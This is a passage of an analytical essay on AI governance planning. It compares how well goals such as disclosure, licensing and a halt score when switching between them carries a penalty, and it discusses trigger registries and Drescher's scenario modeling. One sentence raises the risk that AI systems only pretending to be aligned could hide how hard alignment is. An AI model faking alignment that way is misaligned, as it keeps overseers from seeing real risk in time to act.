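However, the measure ignores the loss from switching and how likely anyone is to need to switch. If switching is possible, a planner can account for the loss by setting a goal's score in each cell to the higher of two numbers: its original score, and the best score in that cell minus the loss from switching.

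Suppose switching late lowers the score by 15 points, and only disclosure leaves the planner free to switch. Disclosure's scores rise from 45, 40, 50 and 45 to 45, 65, 80 and 65. It now wins under equal weighting (average 63.75), maximin (lowest score 45) and minimax regret (largest regret 15). Without switching, no set of probabilities gave it the highest expected value.

But giving this advantage to disclosure alone would be unfair, because a licensing system could also become stricter until it amounted to a halt. The table gives each goal's average under equal weighting.

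| Goal | No switching | Only disclosure can switch | Every goal can switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 45.00 | 63.75 | 63.75 |
| Halt | 48.75 | 48.75 | 68.75 |
| Licensing | 56.25 | 56.25 | 71.25 |
| Security | 54.50 | 54.50 | 67.50 |

If switching away from any goal carries the same penalty, disclosure is last again and licensing leads by more than it did at the start. Flexibility improves a goal's ranking only if that goal is easier to leave than the others. An analyst who praises one strategy for keeping options open should therefore estimate the penalty for leaving each strategy on the list, as SammyDMartin and colleagues begin to do.

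The planner also has to find out which cell matches reality before it is too late. If only disclosure can switch, and the chance of finding out in time is the same in every cell, that chance must be above 60% for disclosure to beat licensing under equal weighting. In practice the chance will vary, because a planner can see timelines getting shorter, but AI systems that only pretend to be aligned could hide that alignment is hard. SammyDMartin and colleagues leave open whether hard alignment would produce clear warnings or invisible failures. If the planner can't tell in time under short timelines with harder alignment, disclosure's score stays at 40 there and its average drops to 57.5, barely ahead of licensing.

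This weakens the argument for Cooperative Development as a default, because switching to a moratorium would matter most if alignment turns out to be hard and time is short, which is when governments are least likely to get a clear signal or have time to act on it. The argument is much stronger on longer timelines.

### Triggers and simulated futures

Deciding in advance when to switch can make a switch more likely. An adaptive plan names the warning signs to watch for, often called signposts, and the action each should trigger. AI companies already do this in their safety policies. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* points to the capability levels at which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise stronger safeguards. But these triggers cover one kind of hazard at a time and take little account of what other organisations would do.

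The paper proposes a public registry to fill the gap. An authority would publish a library of possible crises, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would trigger action, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. A company might post a bond and lose it if it failed to act when its trigger was met. In the table, this would raise the chance that a planned switch happens. It wouldn't help much if the triggers were badly chosen. The paper warns that false alarms would create pressure to relax the standards, and missed alarms would let harm build up.

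Drescher (2026), in *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI Governance*, proposes testing AI policies in far more futures than a scenario matrix covers. A computer model would generate tens of thousands of scenarios. Think tanks could then use Robust Decision Making to find where their policies fail, and adaptive planning to prepare a response. Drescher knew of nobody doing this for AI governance.

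Drescher compares the method to preparing for a game of Othello. A player could test a few general strategies in billions of simulated games, find the positions where the best one does badly, and work on those before they come up. This would be better than asking experts to predict the opponent's most likely moves and planning the whole game around them, because that plan would be useless after the first unexpected move.

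Drescher's AI examples involve much more specific events than the published matrices do. One is whether the factories in Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced AI chips, would survive a Chinese blockade, and whether the US would already have built up a stock of chips. Another is whether a think tank would already know whom to call in Washington and have separate proposals ready for a Democratic and a Republican administration. These details may determine whether a policy that looks good in a four-cell table gets adopted.

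Drescher seems too optimistic in seeing no major obstacle to using a proven method in a new field. A simulated game of Othello is as good as a real one because the rules are known, but AI policy has no such known rules, as the comparison with climate models showed. Running the model 50,000 times doesn't make the guesses behind it more accurate. The model could still be useful for narrower questions where there are real data to check it against, such as how a blockade would affect the supply of chips.

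Drescher does name other weaknesses. Governments and companies may keep the most important signposts secret until it is nearly time to act, which would leave no time to prepare. Think tanks may be too busy to use the model. If several adapt it, they could all miss the same failure, whereas their plans today tend to go wrong in different ways.
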